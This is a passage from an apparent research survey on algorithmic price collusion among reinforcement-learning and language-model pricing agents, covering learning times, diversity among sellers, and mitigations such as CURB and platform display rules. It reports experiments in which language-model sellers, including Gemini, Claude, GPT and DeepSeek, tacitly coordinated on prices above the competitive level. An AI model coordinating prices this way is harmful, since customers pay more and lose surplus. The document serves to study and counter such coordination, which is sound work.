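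Upper-confidence-bound algorithms charged more, though their prices varied widely between runs. None of the three competitive algorithms is known to be mean-based in the form tested. The version of Exp3 that the theorem covers explores heavily for so long that Bichler and colleagues consider it impractical, so the case for practical versions rests on simulations.

In those simulations, when one seller had the market to itself for the first 50,000 of 250,000 rounds, it learned to charge a high price and nearly stopped trying low ones. Prices fell after a second seller entered, but neither Exp3 nor Thompson sampling fully reached the competitive level in the remaining 200,000 rounds. The theorem allows for late entry but gives no estimate of how long prices then take to become competitive. In a more realistic model of the American breakfast cereal market, with 24 products from five firms, prices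 fell slowly under Exp3, and about half of the Thompson sampling runs in one city ended with high prices.

The competitive result also depends on what the other seller does. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) independently proved that two sellers using mean-based no-regret algorithms reach the competitive price when the seller with the lowest price makes every sale. But it also proved that if one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other then optimises against it, prices end up at a substantial fraction of the monopoly level.

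For example, in the invented market, suppose the second seller sets its price at random each round, choosing 1 with a probability of 26 percent, 0.50 with 25 percent and 0.25 with 49 percent. The no-regret seller's best single price is then just under 1, which wins 26 percent of rounds. The second seller wins the rest at 0.50 or 0.25. Both earn about 0.25 per round, and the customer pays about 0.51. The second seller never reacts, so there is no punishment, and the no-regret seller does as well as it could with any fixed price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically that this kind of arrangement can reach about 74 percent of the monopoly price.

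*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, attributes high prices among other families of algorithms to either learned tit-for-tat or statistical mistakes. This example fits neither description. A designer can therefore learn something from a no-regret guarantee about how well one seller responds to its market, but the guarantee does not protect customers unless the other sellers' algorithms are suitable too.

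### How long learning takes

Agents can learn to coordinate after deployment only if they do so while the firm is still running the software. The table converts simulated periods into calendar time at two rates of price change. Frick notes that German petrol stations change prices about once an hour, and Bichler and colleagues cite a report that the average Amazon product price changed every ten minutes in 2018.

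| Learner and outcome | Periods | At one per hour | At one per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning, settled at high prices | 1.5 million | 171 years | 29 years |
| Soft actor-critic, gain of about 30 percent | 50,000 | 6 years | 1 year |
| PPO in Frick's test, gain above 80 percent | 5,000 | 7 months | 5 weeks |
| Exp3, close to the competitive price | 50,000 | 6 years | 1 year |

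Frick explains why tabular learning takes so long. Agents that always priced at random could visit each of the 3,375 table entries 20 times in only 67,500 periods. But an agent can't learn to coordinate with a rival that prices at random, so the agents also need a long stretch with little exploration. When Bichler and colleagues trained tabular Q-learners for 3 million periods, high prices appeared late and abruptly, probably once exploration had become rare enough.

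Soft actor-critic needs fewer periods partly because it reuses data. Frick's agents learned from 128 stored periods at every step, so 50,000 periods of experience gave them about 6.4 million training samples. Reuse has a drawback when the rival is also learning. The buffer could hold 100,000 periods, twice the length of training, so even at the end of training the agents were still learning from their rival's early behaviour.

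Margins may rise in fewer periods in real markets than in most of these simulations. According to Frick, margins at the German petrol stations took about two years to rise after both local competitors adopted algorithms. Two years of hourly prices is about 17,500 periods, roughly a third as many as soft actor-critic needed and about 1 percent as many as tabular agents needed. If learning caused the rise, the stations' software probably learned in some other way or did not start from scratch.

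Sellers that run on language models may need even less time. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model sellers reached sustained high prices after an average of 195 rounds, or about eight days of hourly pricing. These models already have general knowledge from training, so the figure measures how quickly they coordinate, not how long they take to learn pricing from scratch.

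A firm could also train slow learners in a simulator before deployment, but they would still need time to learn to coordinate with an unfamiliar rival. Calvano and colleagues found that rematched tabular agents restored high prices in less than a tenth of the original training time. A tenth would be about 150,000 periods, or 17 years at one price per hour and nearly three years at one every ten minutes. Tabular agents are therefore unlikely to start coordinating after deployment unless prices change very often, whereas faster learners could do so within the working life of ordinary pricing software.

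## Choosing who trains with whom

Most of the simulations so far pair a learning agent with a copy of itself that has the same algorithm, settings and costs. Real sellers may face several rivals, have different costs, choose their own settings and buy software from different vendors. These differences can weaken coordination, but some mainly change which seller profits from it.

### More sellers

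A seller that undercuts three rivals takes customers from all of them, so it gains more than a seller that undercuts one. The table below applies the benchmark's demand formula to larger markets. The fourth column gives the lowest discount factor at which the threat of permanent competitive pricing can sustain the monopoly price. The last column uses prices from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where the sellers were language models told to value future profits.

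| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Lowest δ | Q-learners' profit gain | Language models' price (price index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 1.80 (0.73) |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 2.00 (1.00) |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.63 (0.42) |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.62 | | 1.51 (0.26) |

The required patience rises with the number of sellers but stays far below the benchmark's δ of 0.95, so a lack of patience cannot explain why the Q-learners' profit gain falls. Too little exploration explains part of the fall, since the gain with three sellers recovered to about 0.75 when they explored more. Calvano and colleagues also found that three sellers punished a price cut for longer than two did, and generally more harshly. They note that early experiments with people often found tacit collusion with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never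 with four or more.

Adding sellers lowers prices more when the agents have no memory or foresight. Such agents reach high prices by happening to try the same price at the same time, which becomes less likely with each added seller. In Asker and colleagues' logit market, five such agents ended up charging only slightly more than the competitive price.

The language models behaved differently. In markets of three, they settled at 2.00, the full monopoly price for three sellers, while in markets of five they never settled within 1,000 rounds. Prices were 23 percent above the competitive level with four sellers and 15 percent above it with five. The paper reports 11 and 3 percent because it measures both against the competitive price for two sellers, and it concludes that adding sellers breaks up collusion. Over ten runs per market size, customers benefited only when there were at least four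 sellers, and even five sellers did not price competitively.

### Unequal costs

Economists usually expect cost differences to hinder collusion, because sellers have to settle how to split the profit as well as how high to price. The effect in the benchmark is small. When Calvano and colleagues lowered one seller's unit cost from 1 to 0.50, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to 0.76, and at a cost of 0.25 it was still 0.71.

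The less efficient seller gained more from the arrangement, relative to what it would have earned under competition. With costs of 1 and 0.50, the ratio of its profit to its competitive profit was 27 percent higher than its rival's. Maximising joint profit would have required it to give up sales to the lower-cost seller, and the agents had no way to compensate it. They settled on a division that earned less than the maximum joint profit, which accounts for part of the fall in the profit gain.

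The two agents in these runs had the same settings and trained together until their policies stopped changing. Neither condition is guaranteed when separate firms own the agents.

### Owners who choose how much to explore

If high prices depend on both agents exploring little, an owner might gain by choosing an exploration rate that differs from its rival's. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* treats this choice as a game. Two owners each pick a constant exploration rate for a Q-learner without memory. The agents then play forever, and each owner receives its agent's long-run average payoff.

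In the shared-pool game with g = 1.8, mutual contribution pays each agent 3.6 and mutual defection 2.0. Suppose the owners can choose only between no exploration and a rate of 0.1. The payoffs below, for owner A and then owner B, follow from the paper's results and from the share of time that coupled agents spend cooperating:

| | B never explores | B explores at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A never explores | Both above 2.00 | 2.09, 1.99 |
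| A explores at 0.1 | 1.99, 2.09 | Both 3.51 if coupling takes hold, 2.08 if not |

In the top right cell, A's agent updates only the action it currently prefers. Eventually, B's agent keeps its money for so many periods in a row that A's agent's rating of contributing drops below the value of mutual defection. A's agent then keeps its money forever. B's agent learns to do the same, but it still contributes at random in 5 percent of periods. Each of those contributions costs B 0.20 and gives A an extra 1.80.

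An owner that never explores is therefore guaranteed more than 2.00, whatever the other owner does. (When neither explores, the agents' starting ratings sometimes lock them into contributing, which lifts the average above 2.00.) No equilibrium can give either owner 2.00 or less, because an owner earning that little would switch to zero exploration. The paper proves this for a class of games that includes first-price auctions and a version of the benchmark market. The guarantee is weak, because the payoff could be only very slightly above the competitive level.

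The paper's simulations of the benchmark market, with 40 possible exploration rates per owner, have an equilibrium with no exploration and another in which both owners explore more than would maximise their joint profit. An agent that explores more than its partner discovers sooner that defecting pays, and it exploits the partner until the partner discovers this too. Each owner is therefore tempted to raise its rate a little, and when both do, their agents cooperate less. With more players, each one's exploration does less damage to overall cooperation, so the temptation grows and payoffs fall further than they would at a fixed rate. In these simulations, self-interest weakens coordination but does not eliminate it.

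### Owners who choose every setting

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) lets owners choose their agents' learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor together. With ten values for each, an owner had 1,000 possible settings, and the researchers simulated each of the million pairs 40 times. The agents chose whole-number prices from 0 to 6 and saw only their rival's last price. Sellers had no costs, and the cheaper one served all customers. An owner's payoff was its agent's average profit over 40,000 rounds, including any losses while learning.

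One pair of settings was an equilibrium, with both owners choosing a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. These agents give future profits much less weight than the benchmark agents do, and they never stop exploring. Their prices fluctuated, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. The pairs on the profit frontier, where neither owner could earn more without the other earning less, had unequal settings. Typically, an agent with a low learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor earned more than one with high values of all three.

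Carissimo and colleagues conclude that benchmark-level prices require designers to coordinate their settings, which they call orchestration, and propose that regulators treat steady high prices as possible evidence of it. This goes further than the experiment allows. Owners could choose only constant exploration rates, so the study did not test whether choosing the benchmark's fading exploration would be profitable. Two firms could also end up with matching settings because both accepted the same vendor's defaults.

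The result also depends heavily on whether profits during learning count. In an appendix, the researchers scored each pair only on its final policies. The equilibrium then had an exploration rate of 0.44 and a discount factor of 0.99. The appendix also gives a learning rate of 0.22, which is described there as the same as in the main analysis, where it is 0.12. An owner that can train in a simulator for free would therefore want a patient agent that explores a lot before deployment, similar to the agents that Calvano and colleagues studied.

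### Agents that arrive already trained

Owners who train their agents in advance also have to decide how much the agents should adapt to an unfamiliar rival. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied this as a strategic choice in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners in the benchmark market and sorted the 1,000 policies into groups by how much they earned with their training partner and how well they performed against a rival that played optimally against them. Each owner chose one of these groups, or random starting ratings, and a learning rate to use after deployment. The agents then played 10,000 rounds against rivals they had not trained with.

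With equal costs of 1, both owners could rationally pick policies that had coordinated in training but were easy to exploit, and let them keep learning at a high rate of 0.5. Although these policies had not trained together, they reached about 70 percent of the monopoly profit gain. In another equilibrium, in which owners mixed several strategies, they reached about 50 percent. Continued learning matters here because rematched agents lose most of their coordination when their learning is switched off.

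These agents also restored coordination faster than earlier rematching experiments suggested. Their 10,000 rounds would take about 14 months at one price per hour, or three and a half months at one every 15 minutes. Deployed Q-learners could therefore start to coordinate while ordinary pricing software is still in use, provided their owners train them first and keep the learning rate high.

How much they coordinate depends on what each owner expects of the other. The 70 percent figure comes from agents whose highest starting rating matched the value of lasting coordination. When owners could also choose lower starting ratings, they chose them in equilibrium, and profits fell. Coordination was weaker over 3,000 rounds than over 10,000.

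With costs of 1 and 0.80, coordination did not persist. The low-cost owner mostly chose policies that had coordinated little in training and let them learn very slowly. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2020 cost experiments to this choice, and their data support this. The average profit gain over every pairing of strategies on the menu, including those no owner would choose, was about 28 percent with unequal costs and 32 to 36 percent with equal costs. If the cost difference alone were responsible, that average should have dropped much further.

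Upper-confidence-bound agents earned more than Q-learners when owners could choose only agents of that kind. But a Q-learner with random starting ratings was a best reply to most upper-confidence-bound agents. Other Q-learners easily exploited it, however. An arrangement that looks stable among similar agents may therefore fail once an owner can choose a different algorithm.

Luo and colleagues ran a smaller version with a language model, GPT-5-mini, choosing among four prices for 50 rounds. They "trained" it by putting a record of past play in its instructions. Two of six variants formed equilibria with nearly the full monopoly profit, and both had seen records of play with partners that rewarded cooperation. A variant with no record charged the competitive price unless the game started at high prices. A designer can get such agents to coordinate just by choosing which past partner to show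 them.

### Slow learning as a strategy

Even a proof that agents will end at the competitive price may not protect customers, because owners earn profits on the way there. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, studied owners who choose only how fast their agents learn. Their example has a high and a low price, with these profits for firm 1 and then firm 2:

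| | Firm 2 high | Firm 2 low |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 high | 8, 8 | −3, 9 |
| Firm 1 low | 9, −3 | −1, −1 |

Each agent charges the high price with some probability and continuously shifts that probability in the direction that raises its profit. The low price always earns more, so both agents are certain to end up charging it. But the size of the incentive varies. Switching to the low price gains 1 against a rival charging the high price and 2 against a rival charging the low one. If firm 2 charges the high price with probability y, firm 1's own probability of doing so falls at the rate

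s · (2 − y) / 2

where s is the learning speed that firm 1's owner chose. An agent that cuts its price faster lowers y from its rival's point of view, which makes the rival cut faster as well. The owner gains from undercutting sooner but loses the high-priced rival it was undercutting.

Suppose both agents start at a probability of 0.9 and owners discount profits at a rate of 1 per unit of time. In the numerical equilibrium, each agent learns at a speed of about 0.48, and they take (2/0.48) · ln(2/1.1), or about 2.5 units of time, to become fully competitive. The owners' discounted average profit is 4.3, which is 59 percent of the way from the competitive profit of −1 to the cooperative profit of 8. If both agents learned at a speed of 1, the profit would be only 39 percent of the way.

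Askenazi-Golan and colleagues proved that the equilibrium speed is proportional to the discount rate. In this example, owners who discount profits by 10 percent a year would choose agents that take about 25 years to reach competitive prices. These agents are guaranteed to compete eventually, but they would get there so slowly that a customer would hardly notice.

The incentive is reversed in markets where undercutting gains at least as much against a high-priced rival as against a low-priced one. Faster learning is then always better for the owner, and both owners choose the highest speed available. The benchmark's competitive and monopoly prices do not fit that case, since switching to the competitive price gains 0.030 against a rival at the monopoly price and 0.105 against a rival at the competitive price. But the proof of a slow-learning equilibrium also requires that a low-priced seller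 lose enough when its rival switches to the competitive price too. In the benchmark, that loss must be at least 1.8 times the 0.105 gain but is only 1.4 times as large, so the theorem does not establish that owners there would slow their agents down.

### Language models with different instructions

A language model can set prices without a Q-table or any training on the market. Each round, it receives written instructions and a record of past results, and replies with a price. The owner states a goal in the instructions to influence how much weight the model puts on future profits, but the model may not apply that goal the way a Q-learner applies its discount factor δ.

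*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested this in the benchmark market with an open model from DeepSeek. Patient models had a stated discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted ones had 0. The researchers repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each instead of ten.

| Average price | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 |
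| Only one can see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 |

The stated goal clearly affects prices. Two patient DeepSeek models took an average of 195 rounds to settle, but that includes the 100 rounds in a row that a pair's prices had to stay within 5 percent of each other to count as settled. Two short-sighted models also settled, after 159 rounds, at the competitive price, so settling quickly is not evidence of coordination unless the price is high.

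The paper presents the middle rows as evidence that differences between sellers make collusion fragile. This is a fair interpretation for the DeepSeek model. For GPT-5-mini, the differences lowered the price from 2.31 to 2.00 or 2.09, still above the monopoly price of 1.925. At 2.00, customers keep a surplus of 0.275, compared with 0.327 under joint monopoly. A simple instruction to avoid collusion had a much larger effect, lowering the price for two patient models to 1.04, barely above cost.

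Differences between the sellers also decided who earned more. In the run the paper describes in detail, the patient DeepSeek model charged about 1.65, and its rival, which was told to ignore the future, charged about 1.60. At those prices, the demand formula gives a profit of 0.264 for the patient model and 0.298 for its rival, both above the competitive profit of 0.223.

Pairing models of different sizes did little to protect customers. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion took more than twice as long to settle on a price as models of equal size, but the price was almost the same, at 1.78. The paper describes the larger model as a leader that sets the price and the smaller one as a follower. In the run it describes in detail, however, the larger model ended at a slightly lower price than its rival, 1.75 against 1.80, and so earned the larger profit.

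### A language model against a Q-learner

In the same paper, the patient DeepSeek model played against a Q-learner that had trained against another Q-learner. Their prices never settled in any of the 20 runs of 1,000 rounds. The language model held its price steady and wrote that it hoped to encourage cooperation, while the Q-learner kept jumping between prices. The lower final-round price averaged 1.51 (2 percent above the competitive price) when the Q-learner's policy was frozen and 1.58 (8 percent above) when it kept learning.

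The paper suggests that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm, but its experiment provides little support for this. Its Q-learners used an exploration decay of 0.004, a thousand times faster than the benchmark's. At that rate, an agent makes about 250 random choices, and each of the 3,375 entries in its table gets 0.02 random visits on average, instead of 21.5 at the benchmark's rate. Unless the printed value is a mistake, the language model faced an agent that had hardly explored its options. A better-trained Q-learner might have responded more consistently to high prices.

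Agents can also fail to settle without competing. The pairs in which the Q-learner kept learning ended with higher prices than some pairs of language models that settled.

### People against algorithms

Many firms that adopt pricing software will compete with firms where people still set prices. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2021) compared markets where the sellers were people, self-learning algorithms or a mix of both. With two sellers, prices tended to rise with the number of algorithms. With three, algorithms weakened competition only if most sellers used one and the people were inexperienced.

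*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that margins at German petrol stations rose only where all the local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing. This fits the idea that coordination needs similar agents on both sides. It also fits a simpler explanation, that high prices require every seller to react quickly, since a person who changes prices once a day cannot respond to a rival's price cut within the hour.

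### Markets of mixed language models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tests diversity most directly. Four sellers in the benchmark market used the cheapest language models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to a minimum. Lee ran every possible market with four copies of one model or two copies each of two models, plus a market with one copy of each model. Each market had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The last column below shows customers' final surplus on a scale where 0 is the joint monopoly level and 1 is the competitive level.

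| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

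The average profit gain was 0.31 in markets that mixed models and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the outcome depended on which models were mixed. Gemini always opened at 3.00, well above the monopoly price, and all the models adjusted their prices most in the first 30 rounds. After that, Gemini and Claude almost stopped reacting, so prices tended to stay at the level they had reached, which was higher when they had started higher. Adding two Gemini sellers to two DeepSeek sellers produced a profit gain of 0.73, compared with 0.24 for DeepSeek alone.

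Gemini led prices up in that market but did not collect most of the profit. It charged 1.85 on average, while DeepSeek charged 1.79. The six-cent difference was worth 28 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit to each DeepSeek seller. It lasted because Gemini rarely retaliated. After round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price only 22 percent of the time in the round after a rival undercut them. Across all pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee points out that a legal rule aimed at the firm that led prices up would catch one of the firms that gained least.

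The market with one of each model was the exception, with prices close to competitive. Its profit gain was 0.38 below the average for uniform markets. The evidence for this effect is the strongest among the seven mixed markets, but it remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons on only one of Lee's two tests. The experiment also does not show that variety itself was the cause, because the market included a GPT seller and GPT's prices kept drifting in every combination. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. A market of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which Lee did not run, would help to separate the effect of variety from that of GPT.

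On this evidence, diversity among agents more often changes who profits than whether customers overpay. Customers were protected when the mix included a seller that kept undercutting or never settled, but harmed when it included one that started with high prices and kept them there. Designers should therefore test agents in the combinations they are likely to meet. They should also measure customers' surplus as well as profit, because four GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits while leaving customers worse off than under a monopoly. Their prices had drifted so high that many people stopped buying.

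## A procedure for training agents without harmful coordination

Besides changing how much agents explore, remember or know, a designer can change what they earn rewards for. Sivachandran and Paleja do this with CURB (Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection). It penalises each seller for reacting to its rival's price cuts and gives it artificial experience of cuts that went unpunished.

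### How CURB works

CURB adds four steps to ordinary Q-learning:

1. It sorts the rival's prices over the last 500 periods into cuts, meaning prices below the median, and all others.
2. It compares the prices the seller charged right after a cut with those it charged after any other price. The measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all prices, of the gap between the two probabilities. It is 0 if the seller behaves the same way in both cases and 1 if the two sets of prices never overlap.
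3. It subtracts λ times this distance from the seller's profit before the usual update.
4. Every 100 periods, it adds five invented experiences in which the seller undercuts while its rival keeps its price high. The demand formula supplies the profit.

Suppose a seller charges 1.78 in 90 percent of periods after its rival kept its price up, and 1.54 in the rest. After the rival cuts its price, the seller charges 1.78 in 20 percent of periods and 1.54 in 80 percent. The distance between these two price distributions is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7, so with λ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.14 per period. Profits are scaled so that monopoly profit is 1 and competitive profit is 0.66. The penalty is therefore about two fifths of the 0.34 the seller gains from monopoly pricing.

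Over 20 runs in the benchmark market, the profit gain averaged 0.88 without CURB and 0.003 with CURB at λ = 0.2. One seller ended at the competitive price in every run, and the other averaged 1.475. A penalty of 0.05 made almost no difference, and one of 0.10 reduced the profit gain somewhat. Both parts of CURB were necessary. The penalty alone, at λ = 0.2, reduced the profit gain only partly, and the artificial experience alone left it near its original level.

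With three sellers, λ = 0.2 was no longer enough, but 0.5 brought the profit gain close to zero. The same penalty eliminated the gain in a market where sellers choose quantities, and all the penalties tested on deep Q-networks reduced it substantially. In every experiment all the sellers used CURB, so the results do not show what happens when only one does.

### What the theorem establishes

Sivachandran and Paleja also offer a proof that a large enough penalty removes punishment. The proof covers two sellers whose cooperative prices follow a fixed path, and it assumes that CURB knows the exact probabilities of each seller's responses. It allows the rule for recognising price cuts to make mistakes, as long as the error rate η is small enough.

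The proof starts from the fact that a threat can deter a seller only if carrying it out costs that seller something. Let L be the discounted profit that the punishment takes away, and R the difference between the highest and lowest profit possible in one period. The punisher's responses after cuts and after cooperation must then differ by a distance of at least

d = (1 − δ) · L / R

The theorem states that no punishment scheme can be a resting point of learning if the penalty is above

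λ* = R / (d − 2η)

In the benchmark market, R is about 1 and d cannot exceed 1, so the threshold is at least about 1. If both sellers use grim trigger at the monopoly price and CURB recognises every cut, the threshold is about 2.9. For a price war that lasts one period, it is nearly 60. The largest penalty in the experiments was 0.5, so the theorem does not explain why the penalties worked.

The proof also has a gap. A seller's penalty depends on its whole pattern of responses, so if that pattern is stable, the penalty lowers the rating of every price by the same amount. For example, if two sellers use grim trigger and both charged the monopoly price last period, each rates that price at 20 and an undercut at 13.8. With λ = 3, which is above the threshold, and a distance of 1, the penalty lowers each rating by 3/0.05 = 60, to −40 and −46.2. Each seller still charges the monopoly price, and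 its choices in every other row stay the same for the same reason, so grim trigger remains a resting point.

As stated in the proof, the penalty is the same for every price. The proof then assumes that a converged Q-learner has found the best policy overall, taking into account how that policy affects its penalty. But Q-learning compares prices within one row of its Q-table at a time, not whole policies. The case for CURB therefore rests on the simulations, where the penalty varies because it is calculated from recent behaviour, so a seller earns more during stretches when it reacts less. This may be how it learns to stop reacting.

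### Does CURB depend on punishment?

CURB's design is based on the idea that punishment keeps prices high, which Sivachandran and Paleja describe as a modelling assumption. This conflicts with the 2026 audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, in which nearly every trained pair included a seller that could profit from a planned series of deviations.

CURB may still work for the benchmark agents because it doesn't need the threat to deter every deviation. In the audit, the partner's reaction usually made a single price cut unprofitable, and single cuts are the deviations agents test most often. If the penalty removes that reaction, those cuts become profitable. Sivachandran and Paleja found that the rival did not respond when they forced a price cut on a pair trained with the penalty alone, at λ = 0.5.

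This account would also explain why artificial experience alone has a weak effect. Each seller receives 150,000 invented experiences over 3 million periods, which would be 44 per table entry if CURB spread them evenly. But each experience covers only one period, so it corrects only the immediate profit from undercutting. The value of later profits still comes from the table row the seller reaches after cutting its price, where the rival's real reactions have lowered the ratings. Counterfactual updates have the same weakness when sellers are patient.

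A simpler explanation is that an irregular penalty of any kind disrupts coordination. A control could test this by giving sellers penalties of the same size calculated from another pair's history. If prices fell just as far, retaliation would not be the reason CURB works. Calculating best-response gains before and after would also show whether the sellers had learned to compete or had only stopped reacting.

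### Regulators that intervene during learning

The algorithm's owner has to agree to use CURB. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Abada and Lambin considered what a regulator could do instead, in a market where a few operators each run batteries for many households. The operators' algorithms decided when to buy and sell electricity, knowing only past market prices and their own payoffs. The algorithms quickly learned to behave as if they were colluding.

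Abada and Lambin report in *Algorithms in Power Markets*, an early summary of the project, that adding a player that maximises social surplus did not significantly discipline the others. Zhang (2023), in *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*, found the same in their model and in a simpler one. Limits on battery and output capacity also did not raise welfare as hoped, but a suitable tax or a scheme of rewards and punishments did.

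Abada and Lambin found two other remedies that worked. One gave each small generator its own independent algorithm, so that no operator controlled a large fleet. The other let a market participant, such as the grid operator, intervene while the algorithms were still learning and teach them to avoid collusion.

Intervening after deployment may be much harder. RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* describes a report in which the Australian Energy Market Commission warns that the growing use of battery-trading algorithms is creating ideal conditions for tacit collusion. According to RenewEconomy, the Commission considers retraining the algorithms impractical and detecting collusion prohibitively expensive. It suggests that home batteries could disrupt collusion by supplying power when prices spike.

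### Platforms that decide whom customers see

An online marketplace decides which products to show, so it can influence how sellers' algorithms learn without having access to them. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, tested two rules on Q-learners in the benchmark market. Without any rule, sellers charged 1.68 on average.

The simpler rule shows customers only the cheapest seller. It lowered prices by 7 percent but also lowered customers' surplus by about 7 percent, because they could no longer choose between products. Under the demand formula, hiding one of the two products at a price of 1.68 reduces surplus from 0.52 to 0.38, and a 7 percent price cut raises it only to about 0.48.

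The other rule also considers past prices. The cheapest seller wins the display and keeps it until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than 0.30. A seller that breaks a high-price arrangement can therefore keep its customers, and its rivals have to cut prices very deeply to punish it. When this rule applied to 96 percent of customers, prices fell by 18 percent and surplus rose by 25 percent. When the sellers could also observe which of them held the display, surplus rose by 50 percent, with the rule applied to 76 percent of customers.

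Johnson and colleagues varied the learning rate and exploration decay while applying each rule to 70 percent of customers. The simple rule helped customers in 13 percent of combinations and the dynamic rule in 68 percent. Applying the dynamic rule to all customers removed much of its benefit, because the hidden seller then earned nothing over a wide range of prices and could no longer learn from its profits which price was better. In the published version (2023), Johnson and colleagues conclude that gains for customers may require rules that treat sellers unequally and depend on their past behaviour.

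A platform can also learn its rule. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, trained a platform to set a price threshold and hide any seller who charged more. The platform fixed its rule, let the sellers learn for 50,000 periods, and only then received customers' surplus as its reward. Both sellers ended up being displayed and charging 1.24, the lowest profitable price of the five available. Surplus rose to about 0.94, compared with 0.715 at the benchmark's competitive prices.

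This worked only when the platform committed to a rule. Platforms that kept adjusting their rules while the sellers learned did no better than the dynamic display rule. The public-minded battery player may have failed for the same reason, since it also learned alongside the others. However, Brero and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that their method works in electricity markets.

A strict threshold can also shut down the market. When Brero and colleagues raised sellers' costs from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67, a fixed threshold learned at the old cost hid every seller, and customers' surplus fell to zero. A threshold that responded to the sellers' prices performed much better, provided the platform had seen random prices in 40 percent of its reward periods during training. Because that rule allows higher prices, it also gives sellers more opportunity to coordinate. The sellers in these tests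 had little time to learn to do so, as they were still pricing at random 61 percent of the time when the 50,000 periods ended.

### The procedure

Nobody has run the following procedure from start to finish. A step counts as tested if an experiment has measured its effect on learning agents, and as inferred if it only follows from such results.

1. **Define the harm.** List the outsiders, choose a measure of their welfare, and calculate it for the one-round equilibrium using the exact actions the agents will have. Profit is not a substitute, as the GPT sellers in Lee's experiment showed. If the equilibrium is too hard to calculate, train agents that use counterfactual updates, with no memory and δ = 0. If two such agents settle, they settle at an equilibrium. *Inferred from definitions and from the proof by Asker and colleagues.*

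2. **Run two controls.** Train one group with δ = 0 and another with no memory but the original δ. If either group harms outsiders, the agents can do so without deterrence. If neither does, test for punishment in step 6. *Each control is tested. Using them together for diagnosis is inferred.*

3. **Set exploration by visits per table entry.** For two sellers with m prices and one period of memory, the visits formula gives an exploration decay of roughly β = (m − 1)² / (3 · m⁵ · ν), where ν is the desired number of random visits. Twenty visits require a β of 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ with 15 prices and 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with 50, so the larger table needs about 36 million periods before exploration falls to 1 percent. Calculate β separately for each control, and keep a small amount of exploration permanently. *Lasting exploration is tested. Twenty visits is the benchmark's level, and nobody has shown it to be enough.*

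4. **Add counterfactual information.** Update the ratings of actions the agent didn't take, using the rival's actual action, but leave that action out of what the agent sees when it chooses. *Tested on agents without memory. For two patient agents with memory, counterfactual updates removed only about half of the price increase.*

5. **Vary the partners.** Train each agent with several partners from separate runs, including some trained to exploit it, and keep others back for testing. *Inferred.*

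6. **Freeze the policies and test them.** Force price cuts on each agent in turn, rematch agents with the partners held back, and calculate best-response gains. If a network's policy is too large for exact calculation, train a new agent against the frozen one. Any extra profit it finds is a lower bound on the gain. *Tested on Q-tables. The substitute for networks is inferred.*

7. **Intervene according to the cause.** If the agents have failed to learn that undercutting pays, return to steps 3 and 4. If retaliation deters undercutting, hide rivals' past prices, or use CURB if the task requires the agents to see them. For language models, the designer can change the instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also studies expected damages and an additional market participant as interventions. *The interventions are tested. Matching them to causes is inferred.*

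8. **Turn learning back on and test again.** Pair the agents with new partners and let them learn for as long as they will run between inspections. *Tested for ordinary agents, but not for agents that have been through step 7.*

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a designer trains sellers in the benchmark market and gets roughly the averages from the 2026 audit: a price index of 0.67 within pairs and 0.13 after rematching, and a best-response gain of 17 percent.

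At an index of 0.67, customers lose 0.270 in surplus per period, so the agents are clearly harming outsiders. The price grid cannot be the main cause, because sellers who round the competitive price up to the next grid price have an index of only 0.07.

After rematching, the average price is about 1.53. If both sellers charge that price, customers lose 0.055 per period instead of 0.270. The agents have therefore not learned a general habit of charging high prices. If the firm deploys them with learning off against unfamiliar rivals, they should do much less harm than they did in training.

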